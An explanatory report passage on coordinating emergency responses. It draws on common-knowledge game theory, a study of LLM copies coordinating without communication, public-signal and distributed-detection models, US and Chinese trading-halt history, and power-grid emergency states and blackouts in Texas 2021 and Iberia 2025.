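If B has received nothing, there is probably no flood, so B does not switch. If A has sent its first message and received no confirmation, either the message was lost (1% probability) or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.99%). The chance that B received nothing, and so will not switch, is therefore slightly more than half. Since a company loses more by switching alone than it gains by switching together, A does not switch either. If B has received one message but no reply to its confirmation, B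 can reason about A in the same way, and the argument repeats at every later step. Neither company switches even after 50 messages, when both know about the flood and each knows that the other knows.

The two companies lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An announcement creates common knowledge immediately if both companies receive it and each can see the other receiving it.

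Real companies would probably switch after two or three confirmations. The result requires each side to expect the other to reason flawlessly through every step, and Rubinstein called the example paradoxical. But *Faulty Communication* shows that the result still holds with more realistic timing, and for groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together. A declarer who telephones each company separately would therefore lose part of the benefit of a declaration.

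Copies of one AI model might coordinate without an announcement, because each could predict the others by considering what it would do itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models in single-round games. The copies could not communicate, and the only information they had about the other players was that they were running the same model. The scoring scale ran from −1 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, with 0 equal to the result of a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice.

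Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna almost always scored above 0 in two-player games, and each achieved the best joint result in several kinds of game. The smaller models did worse, particularly when success required the two copies to act differently. Several scored below −0.5 in those games, because copies that reason alike tend to choose the same action. With two teams and three possible actions, nearly every model scored below 0 in most kinds of game, but the researchers tested only small models there to save money.

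These results suggest that identical cars might all pull over without a signal, but could struggle to decide which of them should keep running a route to the hospital. An announcement can assign those roles.

### When a public signal carries too much weight

An announcement that helps systems act together can also lead them all into the same mistake. In Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, many agents each try to match an action to an unknown state of the world, which here could be the severity of a crisis. Everyone sees the same public signal, y, and each agent also has a private signal, x. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error, and is α for the public signal and β for the private ones. Agents also want to be close to one another, and they give this aim a weight r between 0 and 1. In equilibrium each agent chooses

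action = (αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β).

If the two signals are equally precise, an agent interested only in accuracy gives each 50% of the weight. At r = 0.75, the public signal gets 80%. The extra weight is rational for each agent because the public signal better predicts what the others will do, but any error in that signal then affects everyone.

The average squared error across the agents is

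(α + (1 − r)²β) / (α + (1 − r)β)².

With β = 1 and r = 0.75, the error is 1 without a public signal. An imprecise public signal, with α = 1/8, raises the error to 1.33. The error returns to 1 at α = 1/2 and falls to 0.68 at α = 1, where the public and private signals are equally precise. Morris and Shin concluded that where people are already well informed, an authority should stay quiet unless its information is very precise.

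Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that commentators had drawn the wrong lesson. In this model, making the public signal more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is never more than 1/8, so harm requires the variance of the public signal's error to be more than eight times that of a private signal. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on information than any single trader does. If the two signals are equally precise, having the public signal is always better than not having it.

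In *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply published with the comment, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions but pointed out that a public signal is better than none only if its precision exceeds β(2r − 1), where β is the precision of private information and r is how much agents care about acting alike. This threshold rises with r and is 90% of the private precision at r = 0.95.

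A power company announcing a blackout would easily meet that standard, because it has far better information than any one car. An official who has to judge within an hour whether a wave of odd errors amounts to an emergency may not meet it. The model may understate the value of announcements, however, because it treats matching the others as a contest in which one agent's gain is another's loss, whereas on the bridge everyone gains from agreement. Morris, Shin and Tong acknowledge that studies using other measures of welfare reach different conclusions. But James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the original warning about announcements becomes considerably stronger if the authority can also act on the economy directly.

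A compulsory mode could go further than over-weighting the public signal and make systems ignore their own detectors. In the same model, the average squared error would then be 1/α. With equally precise signals that is 1, no better than having no public signal. This is a reason for a declaration to set a minimum level of caution and leave each system free to be more careful.

### Sending local reports to a centre

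A middle option is for local detectors to report to a centre that decides for everyone. Tsitsiklis's *Decentralized Detection* reviews the theory for sensors that each send a short message, which can be a single yes or no, to a fusion centre. If the sensors' observations are independent given whether there is a crisis, each sensor needs only to compare its likelihood ratio with a threshold. If the sensors are also identical and use the same threshold, the centre can count the yes messages and act when there are enough.

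Counting reports across systems makes up for weak detectors, just as counting across inputs does within one system. Suppose each of the 1,000 detectors flags 1% of ordinary days and only 5% of days in a crisis. The centre then receives about 10 reports on an ordinary day and about 50 on a crisis day. If it declares an emergency at 30 reports, it will raise a false alarm on fewer than one day in a million and miss fewer than one crisis in 500. It also avoids the 6-hour delay of the declarer in the worked example.

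Tsitsiklis warns that the messages most useful to the centre can make very poor local decisions. For example, a car might report every doubtful junction but stop only at those that are clearly dark. Developers who want both self-detection and central reporting may therefore need two thresholds in each system, one for reporting and one for acting.

This arrangement works less well when the detectors' errors are correlated. If the detectors in the worked example share a blind spot, then in 40% of crises the centre receives no more reports than on an ordinary day, and no threshold will help. For partial correlation, Aalo and Viswanathan (1992) showed in *Asymptotic Performance of a Distributed Detection System in Correlated Gaussian Noise* that if the noise in any two sensors has correlation ρ, an unlimited number of sensors detects no better than one sensor that receives the signal at 1/√ρ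 times its strength. For example, the junction detector caught 37% of dark lights, with false alarms at 1% of ordinary ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a centre with any number of these detectors could catch at most 69% at the same false-alarm rate.

The limit disappears if the correlation weakens with distance, because distant sensors then add new evidence. Cars on one street may all misread the same fog, and reports from across the city can correct for that. A flaw in shared software affects every car that runs it, so distant reports from those cars don't correct for it.

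Better ways of combining votes don't solve the problem either. Kohli tried established methods of weighting the judges and recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when the methods had access to the right answers. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The best single model got 90.5% right, but a majority vote got only 84.3%, because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong answer. A centre also needs another kind of evidence, such as meter readings from the power grid or complaints from nurses.

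Reports also become harder to interpret once the centre has acted on them. Morris, Shin and Tong make this point about central banks, which both watch markets for information and try to steer them. They write that the better a bank is at steering markets, the more it will see "merely its own reflection". In a blackout, cars parked on the centre's orders no longer pass junctions, so they stop reporting dark traffic lights whether or not the power is back. A centre that mistook the lack of reports for recovery would send the cars out again before the power returned.

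## What have trading halts shown about stopping separately and stopping together?

Trading halts show that separate stops can deepen a crisis when participants rely on one another, and that one shared signal can stop trading in thousands of securities within seconds. The evidence that a shared stop calms a market is much weaker. US stock markets have had both kinds of stop for years, with firms or single securities stopping one by one on some bad days and everything stopping together on others.

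### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes. The staffs of two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. They released their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

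The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500. The staffs found that at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. By 2:45 p.m., outstanding offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

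At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in its E-mini contract for five seconds. The pause is a safeguard against chain reactions, in which standing orders to sell at a certain price push the price down and can trigger more such orders. IFM, an industry education body, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. According to CME Group, the market reopened at about 1056.50 and rose to 1097 in the next three minutes, a gain of nearly 4%.

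Share trading broke down at about the same time. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares run automated systems that pause when prices move beyond preset limits, so that staff can check for faulty data or mounting losses. The sudden fall in the E-mini tripped many of these limits. Pausing was a fallback triggered by self-detection, and it was sensible for each firm. But so many firms paused that some shares had almost no buyers left, and investors' orders to sell them went through at absurd prices. The staffs counted more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

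About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms. The rest fell further, some to one cent.

IFM points out that the E-mini reached its low for the day at the moment the pause began. That would fit with the pause having turned the market, but it is a single case, and a pause triggered by a plunging price will often begin near the bottom. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while the price was rising, which counts in the pause's favour because it shows that the recovery did not depend on the original seller stopping. Buyers must have come back, and the five seconds gave them time to enter orders, though at such low prices some would probably have returned anyway.

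The evidence against the separate pauses is somewhat stronger, because the staffs interviewed trading firms about why they had stopped. Some shares also kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, as they would if their usual buyers were missing. The cause of the fall is less certain. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with 22 criminal counts in 2015, partly over thousands of E-mini orders that he had placed just before the crash and allegedly planned to cancel. But the firms' systems would have paused at their limits regardless of who caused the fall.

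FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought CME's five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it might be too short after a big news event. Five seconds is enough time for computers to replace missing orders but not for people to read and weigh the news.

### One signal for every exchange

The US already had a market-wide circuit breaker before the 2010 flash crash, but it could not have stopped the crash. The Dow fell 9%, short of the 10% needed to trigger a halt, and even a 10% fall would not have triggered one after 2:30 p.m.

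The exchanges introduced the first version in 1988, a year after the Dow lost 22.6% in a day. They write the rules jointly with FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, and the SEC approves them. After the 2010 crash they lowered the thresholds, extended the hours and switched from the Dow to the S&P 500, which covers far more companies. The SEC approved these changes on 31 May 2012, together with a new rule for single securities, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The market-wide thresholds have not changed since.

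| Fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | All trading halts for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | All trading halts for another 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Markets close for the day | Markets close for the day |

Before trading opens, a shared data processor, which normally distributes share prices to the whole industry, publishes the three S&P 500 values that would count as a breach. During the day it receives a new value of the index every second. If the index falls through a threshold, the processor sends a message to all its subscribers. The exchange on which each share is listed then sends a halt message for that share, and the options exchanges also stop because their contracts depend on share prices. After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges send messages to resume and hold auctions to find new prices. Other exchanges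 wait for the listing exchange to reopen a share before they trade it.

Choosing the thresholds has been harder than sending the signal. The 1988 rule halted trading when the Dow fell by 250 or 400 points, which were then falls of 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, those point falls became smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but 350 points was only 4.5% by 27 October that year, when the breaker went off for the first time. SEC staff later called for much higher thresholds, noting that the market had fallen by that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945 and that there was little sign of the shortage of buyers the breaker was meant to address.

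In detector terms, that was a false alarm. The exchanges responded by raising the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30% in 1998, and the next serious test, in 2010, was a miss. They then settled on values in between. A rule-based trigger therefore still requires judgement, both to set the number and to revise it when changed conditions make it out of date. Because crashes are rare, the exchanges had only one false alarm and one miss to learn from in more than 20 years.

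Futures regulators and exchanges also have discretionary powers. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a law firm's guide, explains that the CFTC can take the action it believes necessary to restore orderly trading in an emergency. Emergencies include market manipulation, government acts that affect a commodity, and any other major disturbance that stops prices from reflecting supply and demand. Futures exchanges can also halt trading themselves, and the rules generally do not limit how long those halts last. Regulators and exchanges can use these powers to respond to events that no index captures, but traders cannot know in advance when a halt will start or end.

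### The four halts of March 2020

The 7% halt went off four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread.

| Date in 2020 | S&P 500 reached −7% | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On each day, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index reached the threshold, and kept it open until every share was trading again. Trading stopped promptly in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options.

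The signal worked less well for options and futures. The exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that arrived after the halts had begun. CME did not subscribe to the automatic messages, so its staff learned of each halt on the conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps, and CME let the trades stand.

The exchanges had practised for market-wide halts. The data processors run four tests a year, and every exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing a 2019 test of how to reopen the morning after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans, and they later agreed on one. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group recommended extending the tests to more trading firms, with designated firms taking part at least once a year. These firms would confirm that they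 could, or had tried to, receive the halt and resume messages and then send orders in their usual way.

The Working Group also found a single point of failure. One company calculates the S&P 500 at data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but it had no fully independent backup, so an error in its method could disable the halt or trigger it wrongly. The group recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index, and the company agreed to arrange this.

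Two further changes gave traders information they had lacked. Before three of the four halts, E-mini futures had fallen 5% overnight, which was their limit, so traders could not tell from the futures price whether shares would open down 5% or 7%. CME has since moved its overnight limit to 7%. It also restarts futures trading five minutes before share trading resumes, so that share traders have a futures price to look at.

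The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm. Second-to-second price swings were unusually large on the halt days, but after trading resumed they fell to about the level of other days that spring. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, came to a similar view in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. In its study, returns stabilised and selling pressure eased after the halts.

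Both groups were judging the exchanges' own rule, and neither could observe the same days without a halt. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, when prices are often at their most volatile, so some calming was likely anyway. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index neared the threshold in March 2020, and suggested that the market would probably have been fine without stopping. There is much better evidence that the signal reached nearly everyone and that trading restarted than that traders needed the pause.

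### Separate halts on 24 August 2015

The single-security rule, known as limit up-limit down, gives each share or fund its own permitted price range. According to *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), the range is centred on the average price over the previous five minutes and usually extends 5%, 10% or 20% either way, depending on the share's price. If the best available prices stay beyond a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that security stops for five minutes.

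On 24 August 2015, amid fears about the Chinese economy, these halts went off 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. The market-wide halt did not go off because the S&P 500 fell by less than 6%. SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar cited an estimate that about 85% of the halts were in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold baskets of shares but trade like single shares, as Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* reported.

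An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because trading firms compare the two and profit from any gap. That morning, nearly half of the securities that ETFs held did not start trading when the NYSE opened, because of safeguards against a rout. Without those prices, the firms could not work out what the ETFs were worth. ETF prices plunged, which triggered trading halts in the ETFs too. Every halt may have been correct under its own rule, but each missing price made other securities harder to value.

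Late openings on the NYSE cannot fully explain the swings, since a fund that tracks companies listed on Nasdaq, a rival exchange, also swung wildly. Exchanges had made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016). The heads of NYSE and another exchange group, BATS, blamed flaws in the trading rules rather than the design of ETFs. ICI agreed, but it represents fund companies, and the heads of the exchanges had less reason to blame the rules of their own markets.

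In March 2020 trading halted market-wide four times, but only four S&P 500 shares had paused individually before those halts, three on 9 March and one on 18 March. On 16 March the market-wide halt came too early for any share to pause first. Single-security halts can also miss a steady fall because they use a price range based on the last five minutes, which moves down with the price, whereas the market-wide rule compares the index with the previous day's close. Some sequential tests for distribution shift have the same weakness as the single-security rule.

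A market-wide halt avoids the problem of August 2015, because an ETF and the shares it holds stop together. But restarting is harder. The World Federation of Exchanges found that firms that supply offers to buy and sell became more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after single-share ones. How trading restarts also matters. In March 2020, some exchanges could extend an ETF's reopening auction if the price was outside a set range. ETFs on those exchanges were less likely to halt again within half an hour than ETFs on Nasdaq, which lacked this feature then but has since added it.

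Traders sometimes treat a halt on one exchange as a public signal to stop trading on others, even where no rule requires it. Guillaumie and colleagues studied 8,896 halts in individual securities on European exchanges in 2016. Many of the securities also traded on smaller exchanges, which stayed open, but trading there fell drastically as investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. Overall, prices were significantly less volatile after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

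### Does a known threshold speed up the fall?

When a halt has a published threshold, traders who fear being trapped may sell before the market reaches it, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. If it occurs, a rule-based trigger would cause some of the emergencies it is meant to contain.

Chen and three co-authors compared two model markets that were identical except that one had a circuit breaker. In the model, an investor who holds shares during a halt cannot sell in response to news, so holding them is riskier. As prices fall toward the threshold for a halt, investors become less willing to hold shares, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall makes a halt more likely, which increases the pressure to sell. The breaker generally lowered share prices and made them much more volatile near the threshold.

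The same researchers then examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a threshold, prices became more volatile and more prone to sharp falls, and people traded more heavily. Vereckey describes these results as broadly consistent with the model. They are also consistent with there being no magnet effect. A market near the 7% threshold has already fallen a long way, usually because of bad news, and trading after bad news is volatile with or without a circuit breaker. There is also little data from close to the threshold. By the MWCB Working Group's count, the S&P 500 had fallen 6% or more on only five days since the single-security rule began, all of them in March 2020.

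The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders that month tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rush to trade. The Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, arguing that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. That argument is weak, because an index can be pulled towards a 7% fall and still fall further afterwards. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then turned back, which is better evidence against a strong pull. On 4 April 2025, after US tariff announcements, it closed almost 6% lower, again without reaching 7%.

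The most convincing evidence, for or against halts, comes from comparing shares that had a breaker with shares that did not, rather than studying only a market with one. Brogaard and Roshak (2016), whose work Guillaumie and colleagues summarise, could make this comparison as prices fell because the SEC introduced single-share halts in stages. They found no sign of a self-fulfilling fall. Extreme price moves became rarer and milder in the shares with a breaker, apparently because well-informed traders held back when a halt would have stopped them from using what they knew. But the study covers only brief halts in single shares, and traders may fear a closure of the whole market more.

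Results from other countries are mixed. Guillaumie and colleagues cite a study in Taiwan that found prices sped up clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. They also cite a study in India that found trading sped up only towards the lower limit. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) attributes part of the disagreement to differences between exchanges' rules. It adds that most researchers have had to study individual shares or futures because market-wide halts are rare.

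China provides the most striking case for the magnet effect. On 1 January 2016 it introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market triggered both halts on 4 January, the first day of trading, and again on 7 January, when it closed for the day 30 minutes after opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

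The US circuit breaker of 1997 had a similar design and result. After its first halt, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and the market closed for the day.

| Circuit breaker | First halt | Closure for the day | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | About 7% | Under 3 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| US, March 2020 | 7% | 20% | 13 points |

In both narrow designs, traders coming out of the first halt knew that a small further fall would end trading until the next day. Under the current US rule, in March 2020, the next threshold was 6 percentage points away and would have triggered only another 15-minute halt. A magnet effect is therefore most plausible when a small further fall would trigger a long closure. Two cases cannot prove this, and Chinese shares were already under stress when the rule took effect. Still, they are a better guide to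 badly placed thresholds than the calmer record of the current US rule.

### Other ways to design a halt

Chen recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets, and triggers that respond to direct evidence of disorderly trading as well as to prices. Another suggestion is to make the timing of halts partly random, so that traders cannot rush to trade before a halt begins. About half of the European exchanges in Guillaumie and colleagues' sample do not publish their thresholds. A drawback of secrecy is that firms may be less willing to offer to buy when they do not know how long a halt will last.

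The need for a complete stop also depends on what people would lose by waiting. Draus and Van Achter (2015), also discussed by Guillaumie and colleagues, conclude that halts do the most good when few traders are likely to need cash urgently. A milder fallback is to replace continuous trading with an auction, in which traders enter and revise orders for a few minutes before the exchange matches them at a single price. Many European exchanges do this and end the auction at a random moment.

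A halt can also apply to only some traders. On 7 April 2025, as share prices plunged across Asia, South Korea's exchange suspended computerised programme selling for five minutes but left other orders alone. An exchange could aim a similar halt at AI trading agents if it could identify their orders. It would probably need to stop only their sell orders, because the automated systems that stopped trading in the flash crash would normally have been buying.

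## How do power grids divide emergencies between automatic devices and operators?

Automatic devices handle the first seconds of a power emergency, and people handle whatever takes minutes or longer. A relay, which opens a switch when a measurement crosses a limit, can cut off a neighbourhood before an operator can respond. But it usually acts on one measurement and has one response. Operators can use forecasts, call on neighbouring grids and choose who loses power, if the grid stays up long enough. Operators in Texas had just enough time in 2021, but the final collapse in Spain and Portugal in 2025 took about 90 seconds.

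### Naming the state of the grid

Grid operators classify the condition of the whole system into named states, each with its own aim. *The Adaptive Reliability Control System* (Dy Liacco, 1967) described three. In the preventive state, customers get all the power they want, and the aim is to keep it that way at the lowest cost. In the emergency state, for example when frequency is falling dangerously, stopping the trouble from spreading matters more than cost. In the restorative state, some customers have lost power, and the aim is to reconnect them safely and quickly.

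Dy Liacco also divided control into three levels. Simple logic, mostly at local sites, makes the fastest decisions. A central computer makes slower ones using a model of the grid. Human operators, with the help of computers, adjust the settings of both for conditions that neither takes into account. Dy Liacco disagreed with the frequent suggestion that one central computer should make all the decisions about when to disconnect lines. Even if the communications worked, he thought it unwise for the protection of the entire grid to depend on a single scheme.

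Fink and Carlsen (1978), in *Operating under stress and strain*, set out aims for various levels and types of emergency. Guzmán, in *Improving Power System Reliability Using Multifunction Protective Relays*, lists their five states as normal, alert, emergency, extreme and restoration. Regulation 2017/1485 of the European Union has a similar list, with blackout in place of extreme, and gives each state legal criteria. In simplified form, they are:

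| State | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Normal | Voltage, power flows and frequency are within limits and would stay there after any failure on a prepared list |
| Alert | Voltage and power flows are within limits, but reserves have been over 20% short for more than 30 minutes, frequency has been off for too long, or a listed failure would break a limit |
| Emergency | The grid has broken a limit, part of the defence plan is in use, or essential control tools have been out for more than 30 minutes |
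| Blackout | The area has lost more than half of its demand, or has had no voltage at all for at least three minutes |
| Restoration | The operator has started to carry out its restoration plan |

A grid can be in the alert state while every customer still has power. To detect this state, each transmission operator has to analyse the effects of a list of possible failures at least every 15 minutes. This can give a warning before a failure happens, but only if that failure is on the list.

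Each operator, rather than an outside body, determines the state of its own grid from the published criteria, and informs all the other operators if the problem affects a wide area. A loss of control tools counts as an emergency even if the grid itself is healthy, which makes sense because operators cannot tell whether the grid is safe without those tools. If relays automatically cut off customers under the defence plan before any operator has made a decision, the grid is in the emergency state from that moment, even if no one has announced it.

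### Three levels of alert in North America

North American rules separate the body that is short of power from the one that declares the emergency. The procedure is in EOP-011-4, *Emergency Operations*, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The standard took effect on 1 October 2024, although some parts do not apply until April 2027 (Coyne, 2026, *Standards Update*).

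A balancing authority, which matches supply to demand in its area, can request an Energy Emergency Alert. Only a reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid's safety across a region, can declare one, with or without a request.

| Level | Situation of the balancing authority | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is using all available generation and is worried about keeping its required reserves | It has stopped wholesale sales that it did not guarantee |
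| 2 | It can no longer supply the energy it expected to, but still has its minimum reserves | It carries out its emergency plan, which can include public appeals and cuts to customers who agreed to them in advance |
| 3 | It cannot keep its minimum reserves | It cuts off ordinary customers or prepares to, and transmission operators may agree to relax limits on their lines |

The coordinator can skip levels in a fast-moving crisis. But before a balancing authority requests level 3, it must be running every available generator and have used its agreements with customers to reduce demand. At levels 2 and 3, it must update the coordinator at least every hour. When it can again meet demand and its reserve requirements, it asks the coordinator to end the alert.

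Under the standard, a coordinator who fails to declare an alert for an actual or potential energy emergency commits a severe violation. The standard lists no violation for declaring an unnecessary alert, so a coordinator in doubt has a reason to declare one.

The requester and declarer of an emergency can be the same organization. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, has both roles. In 2021, its emergency levels also had numerical triggers, based on the reserves that could respond quickly to a fall in frequency. Level 1 began below 2,300 megawatts (MW), level 2 below 1,750 MW and level 3 below 1,430 MW. For the first two levels, operators also had to judge whether reserves would recover within 30 minutes without the alert.

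### Relays that act on their own measurements

North American grids run at 60 hertz, and this frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, so relays in Dallas and Houston measure almost the same value and can act together without exchanging messages.

When frequency falls, generators with spare capacity respond first, automatically raising their output within seconds. A 500 MW unit already producing 475 MW can add only 25 MW. If frequency keeps falling, underfrequency relays start disconnecting customers in blocks. In Texas, the relays disconnect the first block, 5% of demand, at 59.3 Hz, and they must cover at least 25% in total.

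Power stations also have underfrequency relays, but these disconnect the generator to protect it from damage. Disconnecting makes sense for each station, but it harms the grid because every generator lost makes the power shortage worse. Similarly, the trading firms that paused separately in the flash crash of 2010 made share prices fall further.

Operators can also order cuts themselves, which is called manual load shedding. *Emergency Operations* requires plans to minimise the overlap between the circuits set aside for manual cuts and those the relays disconnect automatically, because relays cannot disconnect a circuit that operators have already switched off. If relays cover 15,000 MW of demand and operators cut 6,000 MW of it by hand, the relays can remove only 9,000 MW if frequency then plunges. The standard therefore limits manual use of relay circuits to situations where the state of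 the grid warrants it.

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), an inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, contains a small example of this drawback. Some large Texas customers had equipment that would disconnect them automatically if the grid's frequency fell to 59.7 Hz, and ERCOT counted this towards its reserves. On the night of the crisis, ERCOT told some of them to disconnect early. Demand fell by 423 MW within five minutes, but the reserve from such customers fell from 907 MW to 391 MW.

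Automatic and manual power cuts can still conflict when they use separate circuits. If relays disconnect customers just as a large manual cut takes effect, the grid may suddenly have too much power. FERC and NERC warn that frequency could then overshoot 60 Hz, or voltage could rise too far in some places, which could cause more generators to disconnect.

### Texas, February 2021

On 8 February, a week before the worst of the cold, ERCOT told power companies to prepare for severe weather. On the evening of 14 February, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Generators then began to fail, mainly because of freezing, and the grid lost about 6,000 MW of capacity in three hours.

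| Time on 15 February | Frequency | ERCOT's action | Total cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | 59.96 Hz | Level 1 alert | None |
| 1:07 a.m. | 59.87 Hz | Level 2 alert | None |
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.94 Hz | Level 3 alert and first manual cut | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.82 Hz | Second cut | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.50 Hz | Third cut | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.31 Hz | Fourth cut | 8,500 MW |

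ERCOT declared level 3 because reserves were short, when frequency was almost normal. The declaration therefore came 31 minutes before the most dangerous moment, whereas a relay responds only to the current frequency. The first cut seemed to work, and frequency was back at 60 Hz by 1:26 a.m. But more generators failed, including five that removed a total of 1,712 MW between 1:44 and 1:49. A larger cut at 1:20 would have left more room for these losses, but operators had little reason to order one while frequency was recovering.

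At 1:51 a.m. frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on relays at many power stations. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of the output at the time. Relays on customers' circuits could then have cut at most 25% of demand, or about 15,400 MW, which is less than the generation that would have been lost. FERC and NERC conclude that the whole Texas grid might have lost power. Frequency rose above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

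The relays that cut off customers disconnected very little load during those minutes. Frequency bottomed out at 59.304 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which the first block would disconnect, and only about 276 MW tripped, because some relays were so close to their limit. Between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, the power stations' timers were running but the main automatic defence would not act until frequency fell further, so saving the grid was largely up to the operators.

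Their orders took minutes to work, because ERCOT had to instruct transmission operators, who then switched off circuits. At 1:54 a.m., four minutes after ERCOT ordered the third cut, total demand was no lower than at the time of the order. Some of the cuts ordered at 1:55 and 2:00 were still taking effect at 2:02, when frequency passed 60 Hz. With a three-minute timer, people would probably have had too little time to make any difference.

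By then ERCOT had ordered cuts of 10,500 MW. The total peaked at 20,000 MW that evening, and the cuts lasted nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the storm, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, and most of the deaths were connected to the outages. The declared mode probably prevented a total collapse, but it also severely harmed many of the people it cut off.

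Operators had meant to rotate the cuts so that nobody stayed without power for long. But they had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, as well as the circuits set aside for the automatic relays. So much demand had to be removed that the power companies struggled to rotate the cuts among the remaining circuits, and they ended up cutting some relay circuits too. Protecting the relay circuits therefore meant longer outages for customers on unprotected circuits.

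The cuts also worsened the shortage. Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and most of the gas production and processing sites the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers. Some lost electricity in the cuts, which reduced the supply of gas to generators. FERC and NERC could not tell how large this effect was, because the storm was also cutting power to gas sites. *Emergency Operations* now includes a requirement for plans to identify and prioritise critical gas sites, which takes effect in April 2027.

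### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. According to Digital Substation, the first generators disconnected at 12:32 p.m. and the collapse took about 90 seconds. The two countries lost around 31,500 MW of demand.

*28 April 2025 Blackout*, by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, summarises a 49-member expert panel's final report, which the association published in March 2026. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected or quickly reduced their output. It described a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted in Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Voltage rose fast and more generators disconnected, in a self-reinforcing cycle.

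The last stage was faster still. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the times from the panel's earlier factual report. An early generator disconnection came at 12:33:16. By 12:33:19, frequency was falling and the peninsula had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe. Relays in Spain and Portugal began cutting off customers, as set out in the countries' defence plans. Two seconds later, the ordinary power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

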